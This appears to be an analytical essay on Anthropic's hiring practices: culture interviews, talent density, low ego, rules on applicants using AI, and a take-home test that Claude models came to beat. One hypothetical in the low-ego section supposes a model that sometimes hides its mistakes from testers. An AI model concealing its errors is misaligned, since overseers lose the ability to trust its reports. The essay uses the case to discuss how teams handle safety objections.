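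The remaining quality is general good character, which most of the reported questions test for, including those about moral quandaries, unpopular beliefs and difficult feedback. Daniela Amodei's phrase "whatever those are" fits this reading, since a person can show integrity by standing up for values that have nothing to do with AI. She also told ABC News, as quoted by Business Chief, that Anthropic looks for people who are "kind and compassionate and curious", qualities that organisations outside AI would also want.

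Only two of the reported questions are directly about mission alignment. Every interviewer asks "Why Anthropic?", according to Exponent, and it is the easiest question to prepare for. The other, about the share price, concerns a conflict between the mission and the candidate's own financial interest. The emphasis on character may be deliberate, and it makes sense because interviewers have to rely on what candidates say about their motives, and candidates with integrity are more likely to tell the truth. But honest, brave people want many different things, so an interviewer impressed by someone's courage in a dispute over hospital funding still doesn't know what that person wants from AI.

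### Three hard cases

The first case is a safety researcher who thinks Anthropic should not build frontier models (those at or near the limit of what AI can do). The researcher wants the job because the company has the models and colleagues that good safety research needs. Dario Amodei wrote in the essay Fore quotes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", so the researcher rejects the company's strategy.

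Whether the researcher rejects the mission depends on the reason for the objection. If the objection is that Anthropic is speeding up a race, or that nobody yet knows how to build such models safely, the researcher shares the mission's goal but disagrees about how and when to reach it. Amodei allows for this disagreement when he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. If the researcher thinks that nobody should ever build advanced AI, the researcher rejects the mission itself, because the mission includes developing it. That person could be more motivated by safety than anyone else at the company and still lack mission alignment.

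Anthropic has good reasons to hire the first kind of objector for safety work. Someone who doubts the whole enterprise will look harder for signs that a model is dangerous. It would make less sense to put that person in charge of training the next model, because the daily work would go against their judgment. It is unclear whether such people pass the interview. Reports that interviewers reward criticism are encouraging, but none describes a candidate who opposed the company's main activity and got the job.

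The second case is an excellent security engineer who likes the work and has no particular view about AI. The engineer is honest, gets on with colleagues, and would be just as happy protecting a bank. On Daniela Amodei's list, the engineer passes on integrity and collaboration but fails on mission alignment.

Anthropic would probably reject a skilled security engineer who wasn't committed to its mission. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people he refuses* (2026) reports that the company has avoided hiring certain kinds of people even when they were highly skilled. Rejecting the engineer would have a real downside. If a hostile government steals a powerful model, the careful practices of the people who built it no longer matter, so better security may do more for the mission than a more committed employee. Colleagues can also check much of an engineer's security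 work by attacking the system, so motive matters less than in a job that depends on private judgments.

Integrity seems to be most of what Anthropic needs from a security engineer, so a rule that requires mission alignment of everyone will sometimes turn away the better candidate. The argument for refusing an engineer who likes only the work is that security staff have access to the company's most valuable assets and may have to tell an impatient executive that a launch is unsafe. But a person can do that out of professional pride, as bank security officers do without any great love of banking. If two engineers both like only the work, the rule will also favor the one who has read a few of Amodei's essays just before the interview over the one who honestly admits it.

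Huxiu reports an example of the last case. The researcher who described the interruptions had talked about specific, present-day risks, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The interviewer seemed to find these concerns superficial, and the researcher failed the interview. Huxiu suggests that Anthropic regards emotional dependence as a side effect of AI rather than one of its fundamental dangers.

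If the topic was the reason, the interviewer made a mistake by the company's own standards. In a conversation at Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026), Daniela Amodei explains what Anthropic means by safety. She names chemical and biological weapons, cyberwarfare, "user wellness" and child safety. She also compares AI with social media, whose developers did not intend to give teenage girls eating disorders but did not think hard enough about what could go wrong. Emotional dependence on chatbots is that kind of harm, and it could become a large one if enough people come to rely on a machine for company. A candidate who worries about it has aims that fit the mission well, so an interviewer who wanted to hear about extinction was testing for belief in catastrophic risk instead.

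"Hold light and shade", however, refers to unprecedented risks to humanity, and a researcher who discusses AI risk at length without mentioning them may not know the field well, or may have considered them and not said so. The interruptions suggest another explanation, that the candidate had begun to repeat points and the interviewer was marking them down for shallow reasoning rather than for choosing a minor topic. The story comes from the candidate who failed, who had to guess the reason because Anthropic doesn't give feedback. Both explanations may be partly right, since an interviewer who already thinks a subject is minor is likely to lose patience with it sooner.

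### Complaints and the case for the design

The most common complaint is that the interview is intrusive. Candidates told Bloomberg it felt more like therapy than an interview, and Landucci has heard from several candidates that it was unlike any interview they had done. Constantz explained that applicants expect to talk about a project and how it went, but instead have to reflect on past decisions and how they felt about them. According to Exponent, candidates have the impression that interviewers value vulnerability.

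Unlike a therapist, who works for the patient and keeps what they hear confidential, a culture interviewer works for the company, scores the answers and may soon be the candidate's colleague. Some very principled people will tell a stranger almost nothing under those conditions, and an interviewer who treats openness as a sign of good values will underrate them. A candidate who left a bad employer after a painful dispute may also have to choose between reliving it and using a weaker example.

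Others complain that they can't tell what the company wants. According to Exponent, some interviewers say there are no right or wrong answers but still score the responses. A Glassdoor reviewer found the hiring process as a whole polite but too transactional, and thought a company that asks for so much work should be more open about what it expects. The reviewer advised others to ask about the criteria early and "not assume clarity will come at the end."

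Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for some of this secrecy, since coaches would quickly prepare model answers if it published its questions and a marking scheme. But it could, without giving much away, tell applicants that the interview exists, that it covers moral choices at work, that they may decline to discuss confidential or painful matters, and that they may disagree with the company's strategy. The careers page includes none of this information, which would most help applicants who can't afford a coach.

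The best argument for the design is that a rehearsed answer is hard to sustain under follow-up. Anthropic's 2025 guidance encourages candidates to practise their answers with Claude before an interview, though they must normally do without it during the interview. Everyone's first answer should therefore be good, and an interviewer learns more from the fourth or fifth question. Someone who refused to ship a faulty product can say who was angry about it, what the strongest opposing argument was, and what they would do differently, while someone who made the story up has to invent those details on the spot and keep them consistent. Pelaez says that interviewers probe stories for this reason, and that memorised ones can do more harm than good. The method works less well against a true story that the candidate has chosen and polished with help, because the candidate can supply real details.

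Follow-up questions are also why Anthropic leaves the interview partly unscripted, since an interviewer can't plan them before hearing the candidate's dilemma. This makes candidates harder to compare and makes it easier for the interviewer's own tastes to affect the score. Daniela Amodei warned about this in 2024, when she told companies to be as objective as possible about the qualities they assess. An interview with loose questions, a single scorer and something close to a veto fits that advice poorly unless Anthropic trains its interviewers well and compares their scores.

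The invitation to criticise is the other good feature. Most companies claim to want candour, but few make it part of the interview. Candidates can prepare a criticism, but it is harder to prepare for how they will respond when the interviewer argues with it. The invitation may also affect people after they join, since someone who got the job partly by disagreeing with Anthropic has some reason to think that disagreement is safe there. Josh Millet, founder of the testing firm Criteria Corp, writes in The State of AI that alignment of values predicts who stays and who speaks up when doing so is to their disadvantage. His firm sells tests to employers, so it has an interest in the idea that tests can measure such things. But if he is right, the interview could help produce the internal critics that a company in Anthropic's position needs.

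Candidates can also use the interview to decide whether they want the job, which was one of Daniela Amodei's original reasons for it. The senior engineer on Glassdoor who found the process demanding but thoughtful came away with a good sense of the company's engineering culture. Other candidates may realize during an hour of questions about conscience that they don't want to work there, before they have moved to San Francisco.

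## Talent density and low ego

Anthropic wants people who are exceptionally good at their work and committed to the mission, and Dario Amodei thinks a company gains most when nearly all its staff are both. *Talent density* is the share of a company's staff who are exceptionally able. A firm with 40 outstanding people on a staff of 50 has a density of 80 percent, while a firm with 1,000 on a staff of 5,000 has a density of 20 percent, even though it has 25 times as many outstanding people.

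### Why density might beat mass

In November 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Amodei what he meant by saying that talent density "beats talent mass". Amodei compared two imaginary companies (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). The first has 100 people, all very smart, motivated and aligned with the mission. The second has 1,000 people, of whom 200 fit that description and 800 are "random big tech employees". Amodei prefers the first company, even though the second has twice as many of the people he wants.

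Amodei argues that talented people feel inspired and trust each other when everyone around them is also talented. In a company with a mix of talent, he says, people don't fully trust each other, so managers add processes and guardrails and spend their time settling political battles. Such a company can also break up into "fiefdoms", groups that each pursue their own aims. He calls trust and a shared purpose a "superpower" that can overcome almost every other disadvantage.

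This is a strong claim. Suppose each of the 100 people in the small company produces one unit of work. The 200 strong people in the larger company would produce 200 units if they worked alone. If their 800 colleagues contribute nothing, the small company produces more only if the strong people lose more than half their output to meetings and politics. If each of the 800 produces even a tenth of a unit, they add 80 units, and the strong people would have to lose more than 90 percent.

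That is hard to believe of a reasonably well-run company, even in research, where a few ideas can matter more than everything else. Amodei says that a single-digit number of people drove the whole field forward by seeing what happens when neural networks get bigger. If progress depends on rare insights, a company with 200 people who might have one has better odds than a company with 100, unless its bureaucracy stops them from trying their ideas.

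The small company produces much more per employee and has only a tenth of the staff to pay. This matters a lot to a start-up with limited funds, but less to Anthropic, which raised $81 billion from its share sale, according to Fore.

The small company in Amodei's thought experiment also differs from the large one in several ways at once, since it has fewer people and they are both more able and more committed. The 800 random employees of big technology companies would usually have passed hard interviews, so they may differ from the other 200 more in commitment than in skill. If so, the thought experiment supports mission screening more than it supports hiring only the brilliant.

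### Whether the premises hold

Amodei assumes that able people work better among their equals. Fridman compared this to Steve Jobs's remark that "A players" want other A players around them, and Amodei agreed. This is plausible, because an engineer learns more from a sharp reviewer than from a careless one, and few people slack off when nobody near them does. But most people's work depends on the ten or twenty colleagues they deal with every day. A company of 1,000 could therefore put its best 200 people in teams together and give them strong colleagues, even if talent density across the company was low. Teams made up only of top people also have problems, since somebody has to do the dull maintenance, and five people who could each lead a project may spend a month deciding who should.

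His second assumption is that trust makes coordination easier. If one team believes another team's request for computing time is honest, a committee doesn't need to examine it. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that everyone at Anthropic has faith that the others are "working for the right reason". He contrasted this with other, unnamed AI companies where, he said, people work against one another.

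Trust in colleagues' motives reduces the time spent on politics, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. Surgeons use checklists even though nobody suspects them of wanting to harm the patient. A well-meaning researcher can misread a test result, and colleagues who admire the researcher may check it less carefully. A foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit the employee whom everybody trusts. So a developer of dangerous technology should want some of the processes that Amodei attributes to distrust, even when its staff trust each other. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy is a process of this kind.

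Amodei assumes that a mixed workforce needs more rules than a uniformly strong one. That is probably true, but a larger workforce also needs more rules, whatever its talent. Among 100 people there are 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues, and among 1,000 there are about 500,000. Nobody can know 1,000 colleagues well enough to rely on personal trust, so even a uniformly strong company of that size would need formal rules such as an expenses policy.

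A company with many products and customers also needs more people, however talented each of them is. It needs staff to help a hospital whose system fails overnight, negotiate contracts, defend its computers and deal with regulators in dozens of countries, often at the same time. Amodei could reply that density applies within each job, so Anthropic should hire excellent support staff and lawyers as well as excellent researchers. That is sensible, but it removes much of the contrast between density and mass, because the company then needs both.

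His argument holds up best on the speed of growth. Amodei told Fridman that a company can easily go from 100 people to 1,000 and then 10,000 without making sure that they share a purpose. He saw an "inflection point" around 1,000 and said Anthropic had slowed its hiring as it approached that number. It has since grown to more than five times that size. By this argument, a company can be any size as long as it doesn't hire faster than it can choose well. This modest claim is probably correct, though a company under commercial pressure will always be tempted to think it is still choosing well.

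### What low ego means

*Low ego* means being ready to put the shared result before personal credit, rank or being right. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, named it as one of three things the company looks for (Burleigh, 2026, *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*). Cherny also wants generalists, such as engineers who understand design or data science, and "empiricists", who learn from data. He gave the example of someone who has a brilliant idea, hears from a customer that it is wrong, and throws it out. He said people should feel safe shipping an idea that might turn out to be bad, because "it's okay to be wrong".

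Low ego is different from modesty, which concerns how highly people rate themselves or how much they talk about it. Amodei's account of his career shows the difference. He told Fridman that he could name a hundred people at Anthropic who are better than he is at certain kinds of programming, and that he was no better at research ideas than hundreds of former colleagues. He also believes that he saw the importance of scale when most people in the field were waiting for better algorithms. He is modest about his skill but not about his judgment. Whether this shows low ego depends on what he would have done if the graphs had shown that scale didn't help.

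A low-ego person may not be very agreeable, in the sense of liking harmony. An engineer who tells a colleague "your design will fail, and here is why", then drops the objection when the colleague produces a good test, cares more about the design than about winning, but a more agreeable engineer might have kept quiet. Deference means giving way to people of higher rank, which can be a way to protect one's own position. Someone who didn't care about rank would correct the chief executive as readily as an intern.

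Anthropic may want some agreeableness too. Fortune (2026) quotes Daniela Amodei as wanting great communicators who have "excellent EQ [emotional intelligence] and people skills" and want to help others. These are good qualities in a colleague, but an interviewer looking for them could mark down a blunt engineer and pass a deferential one, because deferential people are often charming.

Other employers also look for low ego, sometimes with crude tests. According to Burleigh, the heads of the health company Wisp and the software company Twilio both see candidates saying "I" too often as a warning sign. This mostly tests manners, since any candidate who has read the article can switch to "we". The interviewer may then not find out what the candidate did personally.

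### Low ego and objections on safety

Low ego should make it easier for people to hear that they are wrong. Suppose a team has spent six months preparing a model for release and a tester finds that it sometimes hides its mistakes. A team leader whose pride depends on the launch will look for reasons to dismiss the finding, while one who cares mainly about the result will want to know how often it happens. People also report their own errors sooner if they don't lose status over them. This is valuable in safety work, where the person who made a mistake is often the first to know about it.

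Low ego can make it harder to keep objecting. A tester who objects is in effect claiming to have seen something that many clever and well-meaning colleagues missed. If those colleagues discuss the finding and decide to go ahead, a low-ego employee is supposed to accept that the group may know better. A tester who raises it a third time can look self-important or too attached to being right. High talent density adds to the pressure, because it is harder to believe that brilliant colleagues are all mistaken.

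Cherny's empiricism makes this worse for people worried about rare catastrophes. His example works because the customer answers quickly and a bad idea does little harm. But a model may behave well in every test and still fail later, and until it does, the person who keeps worrying seems to be ignoring the data. Feeling safe to ship something that might be bad is healthy when it's a new button in Claude Code, but not when it's a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

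Speaking to Fridman about his departure from OpenAI, Amodei said that it is usually "very unproductive" to try to make someone else's vision look like your own, and that people should leave with colleagues they trust and build what they believe in. He thinks a successful rival changes a company's behaviour more than an employee arguing with the boss does. He may be right, but an Anthropic employee who followed this advice would resign over a deep disagreement about strategy, and the company would lose both the employee and their criticism.

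Low ego probably helps dissent if managers have less ego than the people who report to them. But when managers treat low ego mainly as a virtue for subordinates, they can easily dismiss any persistent objection as ego.

### Sharing work and credit

Anthropic writes on its careers page that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. In many research organisations, researchers have the ideas and get the credit while engineers build what they ask for. Mixing the roles should discourage ego, because a researcher who has to fix a broken training run is less likely to think of that work as beneath them.

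The company adds that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author. First place usually goes to the person who did most of the work, and researchers build careers on it, so when an engineer gets it, someone else gives up a valuable credit. Opening the competition for credit to more people is fairer, but it might also make the competition more intense.

Anthropic also gives evidence of ability more weight than credentials or experience in machine learning. Amodei's remarks to Fridman suggest why this might raise talent density. He considers open-mindedness the most important quality in an AI researcher and thinks long experience often hinders it, while newcomers look at familiar data with fresh eyes. Anthropic has hired many theoretical physicists, who he thinks learn very fast. The policy has limits, since he also told Fridman that the company had hired many senior people,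 some of them from other AI companies, and a doctorate in theoretical physics is itself a credential.

Ignoring credentials supports low ego because people have to give reasons for their views instead of citing their university. It also makes selection harder. Amodei concedes that open-mindedness is "very hard to look for and test for". This is a problem for the talent density argument, because a company can only keep its density high if it can recognise the people it wants.

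### Skilled people whom Amodei turns away

Shortly before the stock market listing, Amodei told Jamie Dimon in a livestreamed conversation that there are four kinds of people Anthropic won't hire, however skilled they are. News reports followed on 14 and 15 November 2026. According to Gazete Oksijen, he prefers people with low ego who work well in teams and care about the public good, and he screens out those who don't fit the team, however brilliant. These preferences are not the four types themselves, but they show which qualities he values above talent. In the newspaper's headline, he also tells people with the wrong aim not to apply, so motive is evidently part of the list.

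Hindustan Times describes the list as four kinds of people to avoid, while Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026) describes it as four things a candidate must have to get a job. The second version is more demanding because the company would need evidence of a candidate's low ego, while under the first it could still hire someone whose ego it knows nothing about.

Amodei said that Anthropic had rejected many very talented people on these grounds, according to Moneycontrol Hindi. If so, the rejections are better evidence of what the company values than any statement on its website, because Anthropic gave up the work those people could have done. But "many" is vague, and other employers also reject talented people whom their interviewers dislike.

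He also credits these standards with keeping staff at the company, and mentions two people who left and came back within two weeks, apologising. Two returns are weak evidence unless we know how many people left for good. People also don't normally apologise for changing jobs, and those who do may be showing loyalty to their colleagues more than commitment to the mission.

### When the criteria pull apart

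A person can have ability, the right temperament or mission alignment without the other two. Amodei tends to group them together, as in his thought experiment, where the 100 people have all three qualities. This obscures the drawbacks of requiring them all.

If 10,000 people apply for 100 jobs, a company that chooses on ability alone can hire the top 1 percent. If it also requires the right temperament and a commitment to the mission, and only a fifth of the applicants have both, it must hire the top 5 percent of the remaining 2,000. Assuming these qualities are unrelated to ability, its staff will be less able on average than if it had chosen on ability alone. Amodei is betting that the gain in trust outweighs that loss, which is reasonable for teams whose members depend heavily on each other and less so for a specialist who works mostly alone.

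Amodei seems to have made the same bet with people already at the company. When Meta made very large offers to some of Anthropic's staff, he declined to match them to protect fairness and the company's culture, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles to questioning Anthropic's new hires*. Matching the offers might have kept more of the ablest people, but equally good colleagues would have earned less because Meta hadn't noticed them.

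The hardest case is a brilliant safety researcher who cares deeply about the mission but is unbearable to work with. This person insists on being first author of every paper, won't drop an argument, and drives a good colleague out of the team every year. By Amodei's account, Anthropic should say no, and for most jobs that is right, because the team loses the work of everyone who leaves. But the same stubbornness might keep the researcher pressing a warning after everyone else has stopped out of politeness. A company could hire a few such people to find faults, for example by trying to break a new model's safeguards, and not let them manage anyone. That would mean relaxing the rule on temperament for the sake of the mission, which a single standard for all candidates doesn't allow.

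## Whether applicants may use AI to apply

For more than a year, Anthropic asked applicants to fill in its application form without using AI. "Please do not use AI assistants during the application process", it wrote, and applicants had to select "Yes" to confirm that they had read this and agreed. The request appeared next to the essay question, "Why do you want to work at Anthropic?", for which the company suggested 200 to 400 words.

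Anthropic gave two reasons on the form. It wanted to understand applicants' personal interest in the company "without mediation through an AI system" and to evaluate how well they communicate without AI. On the first reason, a spokesperson told Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants*, that the company was looking for signals of what candidates value and for their own answers to why they want to work there. The rule was therefore meant to keep the essay informative as an early step in mission screening.

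The two reasons conflict for some applicants. Someone who cares deeply about AI risk but whose third language is English may write a clumsy essay, and a reader can't easily tell whether the clumsiness reflects a lack of interest. Help from AI might have made their interest easier to see.

### When the request appeared and when it ended

News coverage has confused the dates. Ars Technica found the wording in archived job postings from May 2024. Willison (2025) noticed it on 2 February 2025 and quoted it in a blog post that prompted most of the coverage. According to 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications*, the request appeared in almost all of the company's nearly 150 listings, from software engineering to finance and sales, but not in a few technical ones such as mobile product designer.

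Fortune reported the request two days after Willison's post, in *AI company Anthropic’s ironic warning to job candidates* (Burleigh, 2025). In July, it dated the ban to May 2025 and described a change of mind within months, in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* (Burleigh, 2025). Fortune's own February article shows that this is wrong. The request was in place for at least 13 months, so Anthropic had plenty of time to see what kind of essays the request produced.

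Anthropic stopped asking applicants not to use AI on the essay in July 2025, though some articles date the change to May. That month Mike Krieger, the chief product officer, said that Anthropic was revising its "interview loop to actually let people use AI", since using AI is now part of a software engineer's job. Briefly's *Anthropic is reversing its ban on using AI for job applications* and dev.ua's *It’s an integral part of being a software engineer these days*, which both rely on a Business Insider report, present this as the end of the ban on AI in the essay. But Krieger was talking about interviews, and the old request was still on the form at the end of June, in a posting for Anthropic's *Product Policy Manager, User Well-being*. The July rules let applicants use AI on the essay but not in interviews unless the interviewer allows it, which is nearly the opposite of what Krieger had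 described.

### The current rules

In guidance dated 10 July 2025, Anthropic says candidates should write the first draft of their résumé and application answers themselves, then use Claude to refine it. A candidate who has written that they led their team's move to a new platform may ask Claude to help quantify the results. They may not, for example, ask Claude to write their answers for an AI safety researcher job, which Anthropic warns would produce generic text and experiences the applicant never had.

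Candidates must complete take-home assessments without Claude unless Anthropic tells them otherwise, and it promises to be clear when AI is allowed. The same default applies to live interviews, because the company wants to see how people think through problems in real time. When preparing, however, candidates may use Claude to research the company, practise answers, think up questions for the interviewer and make a study guide that includes AI safety concepts.

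Anthropic changed the application form to match. Applicants used to agree to a request, but in a posting with the newer wording, *Policy Communications Manager*, they select "Yes" to confirm that they understand the guidelines. The wording of the essay question is unchanged. The posting asks for "a superb written and verbal communicator", but the form no longer tests whether an applicant can write well without AI. Anthropic has in effect given up the second of its original reasons at this stage and has to check unaided communication later.

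Anthropic has not explained in any detail why it changed its mind. Jimmy Gould, its head of talent, wrote on LinkedIn that the approach "isn't revolutionary, but it's intentional", and that the company was experimenting with fairness and bias in mind. Burleigh guesses that the old rule was hard to police, that the new one gets candidates using Anthropic's product, and that it is only fair to let applicants use a tool the company uses on them. The first guess is the most convincing, because a company can do little to enforce a rule if it can't tell who has broken it.

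The July 2025 guidance still seems to be in force. The page still had its July 2025 date in July 2026. Anthropic linked to it from a job posted that August, *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), and still pointed candidates to its AI guidance on the careers page in November. Interviewers can make exceptions, so Huxiu slightly overstates the rule when it reports that candidates may not use AI in any of the five interview rounds.

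Anthropic said in 2025 that it would review the guidance regularly as AI improved. The text has not changed for at least a year, although Claude improved a great deal in that time. Individual teams have therefore probably adapted faster than the general rules. The manager who dropped coding interviews is an example.

### What an essay shows about motive

A "Why Anthropic?" essay is evidence of motive only if people who care about the mission tend to write different essays from people who don't. Without a chatbot, writing 300 specific words about one company takes an evening of reading and thought, which someone sending out fifty applications usually won't spend. The essay was therefore a weak example of a *costly signal*, meaning behaviour that shows a motive because people without that motive wouldn't make the effort, but a chatbot reduces the effort to about a minute.

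Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them care about the mission. Without AI, 60 percent of those 200 write a convincing essay, and so do 15 percent of the other 800. That makes 240 convincing essays, half of them from people who care. If everyone uses AI and 90 percent of each group write a convincing essay, there are 900 convincing essays, and only a fifth come from people who care. That is the same as their share of all applicants, so a convincing essay no longer helps a recruiter judge motive.

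These numbers are invented, and the real situation is probably somewhere in between. Much depends on whether readers can recognise AI text. 404 Media calls it nearly undetectable but cites no study, and someone quoted in Xataka On's *Anthropic Adds a Warning to Its Job Applications* thinks nobody can tell if the applicant uses AI "in the right way". Burleigh cites a 2024 CV Genius survey in which about 74 percent of hiring managers said they could spot AI in an application. The survey didn't test whether they were right, and managers never find out about the letters that fooled them. Most likely they catch applicants who paste in a chatbot's first answer but miss those who spend ten minutes editing it.

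The essay still has some uses. Claude can write that an applicant has worried about AI since university, but it can't give them a history of leaving a good job to retrain or running a reading group for two years. If the essay includes facts like these, an interviewer can ask about them. A lazy essay can also fairly count against a candidate, since someone who really wanted this job would have tried harder, but a good essay should count for very little.

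Anthropic's requirement that candidates write the first draft themselves does not guarantee a sincere application. One of the prompts it suggests for interview preparation is "What does Anthropic value in candidates based on their public information?" An applicant could ask Claude this, write a draft around the answer and have Claude polish it, all within the rules, and the essay could still have little to do with why they want the job. Even perfect enforcement of the old ban would not have made the essays sincere, since applicants can flatter an employer without AI.

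### Whether the ban rewarded honesty

Applicants could break the old rule at almost no risk. Burleigh cites 2024 data from the research firm Neurosight showing that about 57 percent of job candidates used ChatGPT in their applications. That figure covers applicants in general, and Anthropic's may have used AI less after being explicitly asked not to, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them complied. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the request to achieve nothing, writing "Fat lot of good that will do" (Marcus, in *Irony too funny for words*).

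Even if honest people would obey the rule and others wouldn't, it could test character only if Anthropic could see who had obeyed. Anthropic saw only the essays, so the rule favoured honest applicants only if their essays did better.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 equally keen applicants, 60 obey the rule and 40 secretly use AI. If readers pass 30 percent of the unaided essays and 50 percent of the aided ones, 18 honest and 20 dishonest applicants get through, and the honest share falls from 60 to 47 percent. If readers prefer the unaided essays and the pass rates are reversed, 30 honest and 12 dishonest applicants get through, and the honest share rises to 71 percent.

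The second case is plausible. In the CV Genius survey, about 80 percent of hiring managers disliked AI-generated CVs and cover letters, and a good writer with something to say could probably write a better application than a 2024 chatbot. But a weak writer could not, so the rule most disadvantaged honest people who write badly. As the models improved, it also put honest applicants in general at a greater disadvantage.

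The request still had some merit. Applicants who selected "Yes" and then used AI were breaking a promise, which some people won't do even if they would happily take a shortcut. It also gave Anthropic a fair reason to reject a candidate who later didn't recognise their own essay. But an applicant who disagreed with the rule and truthfully answered "No" probably hurt their chances, even though they had shown some of the integrity that Anthropic looks for in the culture interview.

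The 2025 guidance puts honest applicants at less of a disadvantage. They can now have Claude fix their grammar and tighten their argument, which was most of what rule-breakers gained before. It is even harder to check whether someone wrote the first draft alone than whether they used AI at all, but applicants gain less by breaking the new rule.

Cheating with AI is still a problem in take-home assessments, where AI is normally not allowed but candidates work alone and can gain a lot by using it. The engineer Tristan Hume explains in Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) that the company has kept redesigning one test for engineers partly because Claude Opus 4 did better on it than most human applicants given the same time.

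### The charge of hypocrisy

Futurism's *Appli Can't* called the original request hypocrisy, since job seekers already face automated filters and AI interviewers, yet an AI company was telling them not to use AI themselves. 404 Media similarly complained that Anthropic was trying to get around a problem it was helping to create. ITPro was more sympathetic and took the request as a sign that the firm was prioritizing human qualities.

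Anthropic encourages AI at work but forbade it in applications. This isn't hypocritical, because an application and a job have different purposes. A firm that makes calculators can ask an applicant to do a sum by hand to check whether the applicant understands it. Anthropic was also open about the difference, and wrote in the request itself that it encourages staff to use AI in their roles. This defence is strongest for the question about motive, because an applicant can't delegate wanting the job to Claude the way an employee can delegate a report and still be doing the job.

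The defence is weaker for communication skill. An employer should test people under the conditions they will work in, unless it has a reason not to, and very little work at Anthropic now happens without AI. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Testing how well someone writes without AI is therefore slightly artificial there.

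Interviewing candidates without AI still has a purpose, though. Wilmers and colleagues also find that human attention now limits how much AI agents can achieve. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Someone who can't tell a good argument from a bad one without help will be poor at supervising agents, and an interview without AI is one way to identify such people. Another is to give candidates an AI system and watch how they handle its mistakes. Huxiu reports that Google has moved in this direction by letting candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews to see how fluently they work with AI. Huxiu sides with Anthropic, arguing that people who still think independently without AI are now scarce. For most jobs, an employer would want to know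 both how well candidates think without AI and how well they work with it. Anthropic's guidance leaves room to test both, because interviewers and test-setters can allow AI when they choose.

The strongest version of the complaint is that Anthropic treated candidates unequally if it used Claude to choose its questions and write to them while forbidding them to use it in their replies. In May 2025 Burleigh could not find out whether Anthropic's hiring managers used AI. Two months later Anthropic disclosed that they did and relaxed the rule for applicants, which answers most of this complaint.

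### How Anthropic uses Claude in hiring

Anthropic says in its 2025 guidance that it uses Claude to create job descriptions, draft messages to candidates, and help with interview questions, transcripts, hiring figures and the search for candidates. The company says that it does not train Claude on candidates' data and that Claude makes no hiring decisions. It cites this openness when it asks candidates to be equally transparent about following the rules.

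The statement about decisions is reassuring but covers less than it seems to. When Claude searches for people to approach, it affects who is invited to apply, and nobody at Anthropic decides against the people it overlooks. If Claude tends to find people who write publicly about AI in a certain way, the company will interview more of them, even though humans make every hiring decision. Interview questions can have a similar but smaller effect, because a question Claude helped write may suit some kinds of candidate better than others.

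The list does not include reading, scoring or ranking applications. If it is complete, people read the essays. But Anthropic doesn't rule out having Claude summarise or sort applications before a recruiter sees them, and a recruiter with thousands to read would be tempted to rely on Claude's ordering. Anthropic could settle this by adding a sentence to the guidance saying whether Claude is used this way.

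## Testing skill when AI can pass the test

An employer can learn about candidates' skill from a take-home assessment only if they add something that the available AI does not. Suppose ten applicants working alone would score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and a chatbot scores 55. The five weakest do better by handing in the chatbot's answer, so they all score 55 and the employer can't rank them, though it can still identify the best applicants. Once a newer model scores 100, all ten can hand in its answer, and the employer can't tell any of them apart.

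Anthropic went through both stages with a test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips used for AI models. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, describes this in Anthropic's January 2026 post on AI-resistant evaluations.

### The performance-engineering test

In November 2023 the company was about to train a much larger model and was short of performance engineers. Hume asked people on Twitter to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the company could put through its normal interviews, so he spent two weeks designing a take-home test to sort them.

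Candidates had four hours to speed up a program for a simulated chip. The program traces many routes through a tree, a structure in which each step leads to one of several branches, and it starts out doing everything one step at a time. The chip has several cores that can share the work. It can also apply one instruction to many pieces of data and carry out several instructions in a single clock cycle, the chip's basic unit of time. Candidates had to reorganise the program to use these capabilities, and in the original version of the test they had to fix a bug first. Their score was the number of clock cycles the finished program needed.

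Hume wanted the task to resemble the job without requiring specialist knowledge, and to be deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish. He avoided problems that depend on a single insight because luck plays a large part in solving them. Anthropic normally forbids AI in take-home assessments, but Hume allowed it because engineers use AI at work and he expected a long problem to be hard for a model to complete alone. Candidates who relied on Claude were therefore not cheating, and stricter enforcement would not have prevented what followed.

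About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineering team. The top scorer in the first batch soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best performers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little on their résumés. These are good signs, but Anthropic never saw how the people it rejected would have done in the job, and Hume gives no figures for how closely scores matched later performance.

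### How Claude caught up

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by leaving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. The test could still identify the very best candidates, but it could not rank the rest.

Hume found the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 there. He wrote cleaner starting code, added new features to the chip, and removed the part about multiple cores, which Claude had already solved. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two, because scheduling the longer test was delaying applications by weeks. The shorter limit was easier on candidates but reduced their advantage over Claude, which is greatest when they have plenty of time.

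Version 2 of the test lasted several months. A pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing mark in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed ruled out further progress. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the trick, and after two hours it had matched the best human score for that time limit. The person who set that score had used Claude 4 heavily. Candidates would not normally get Hume's hint, but Claude had already passed without it, so they could have passed by having Claude do the whole test.

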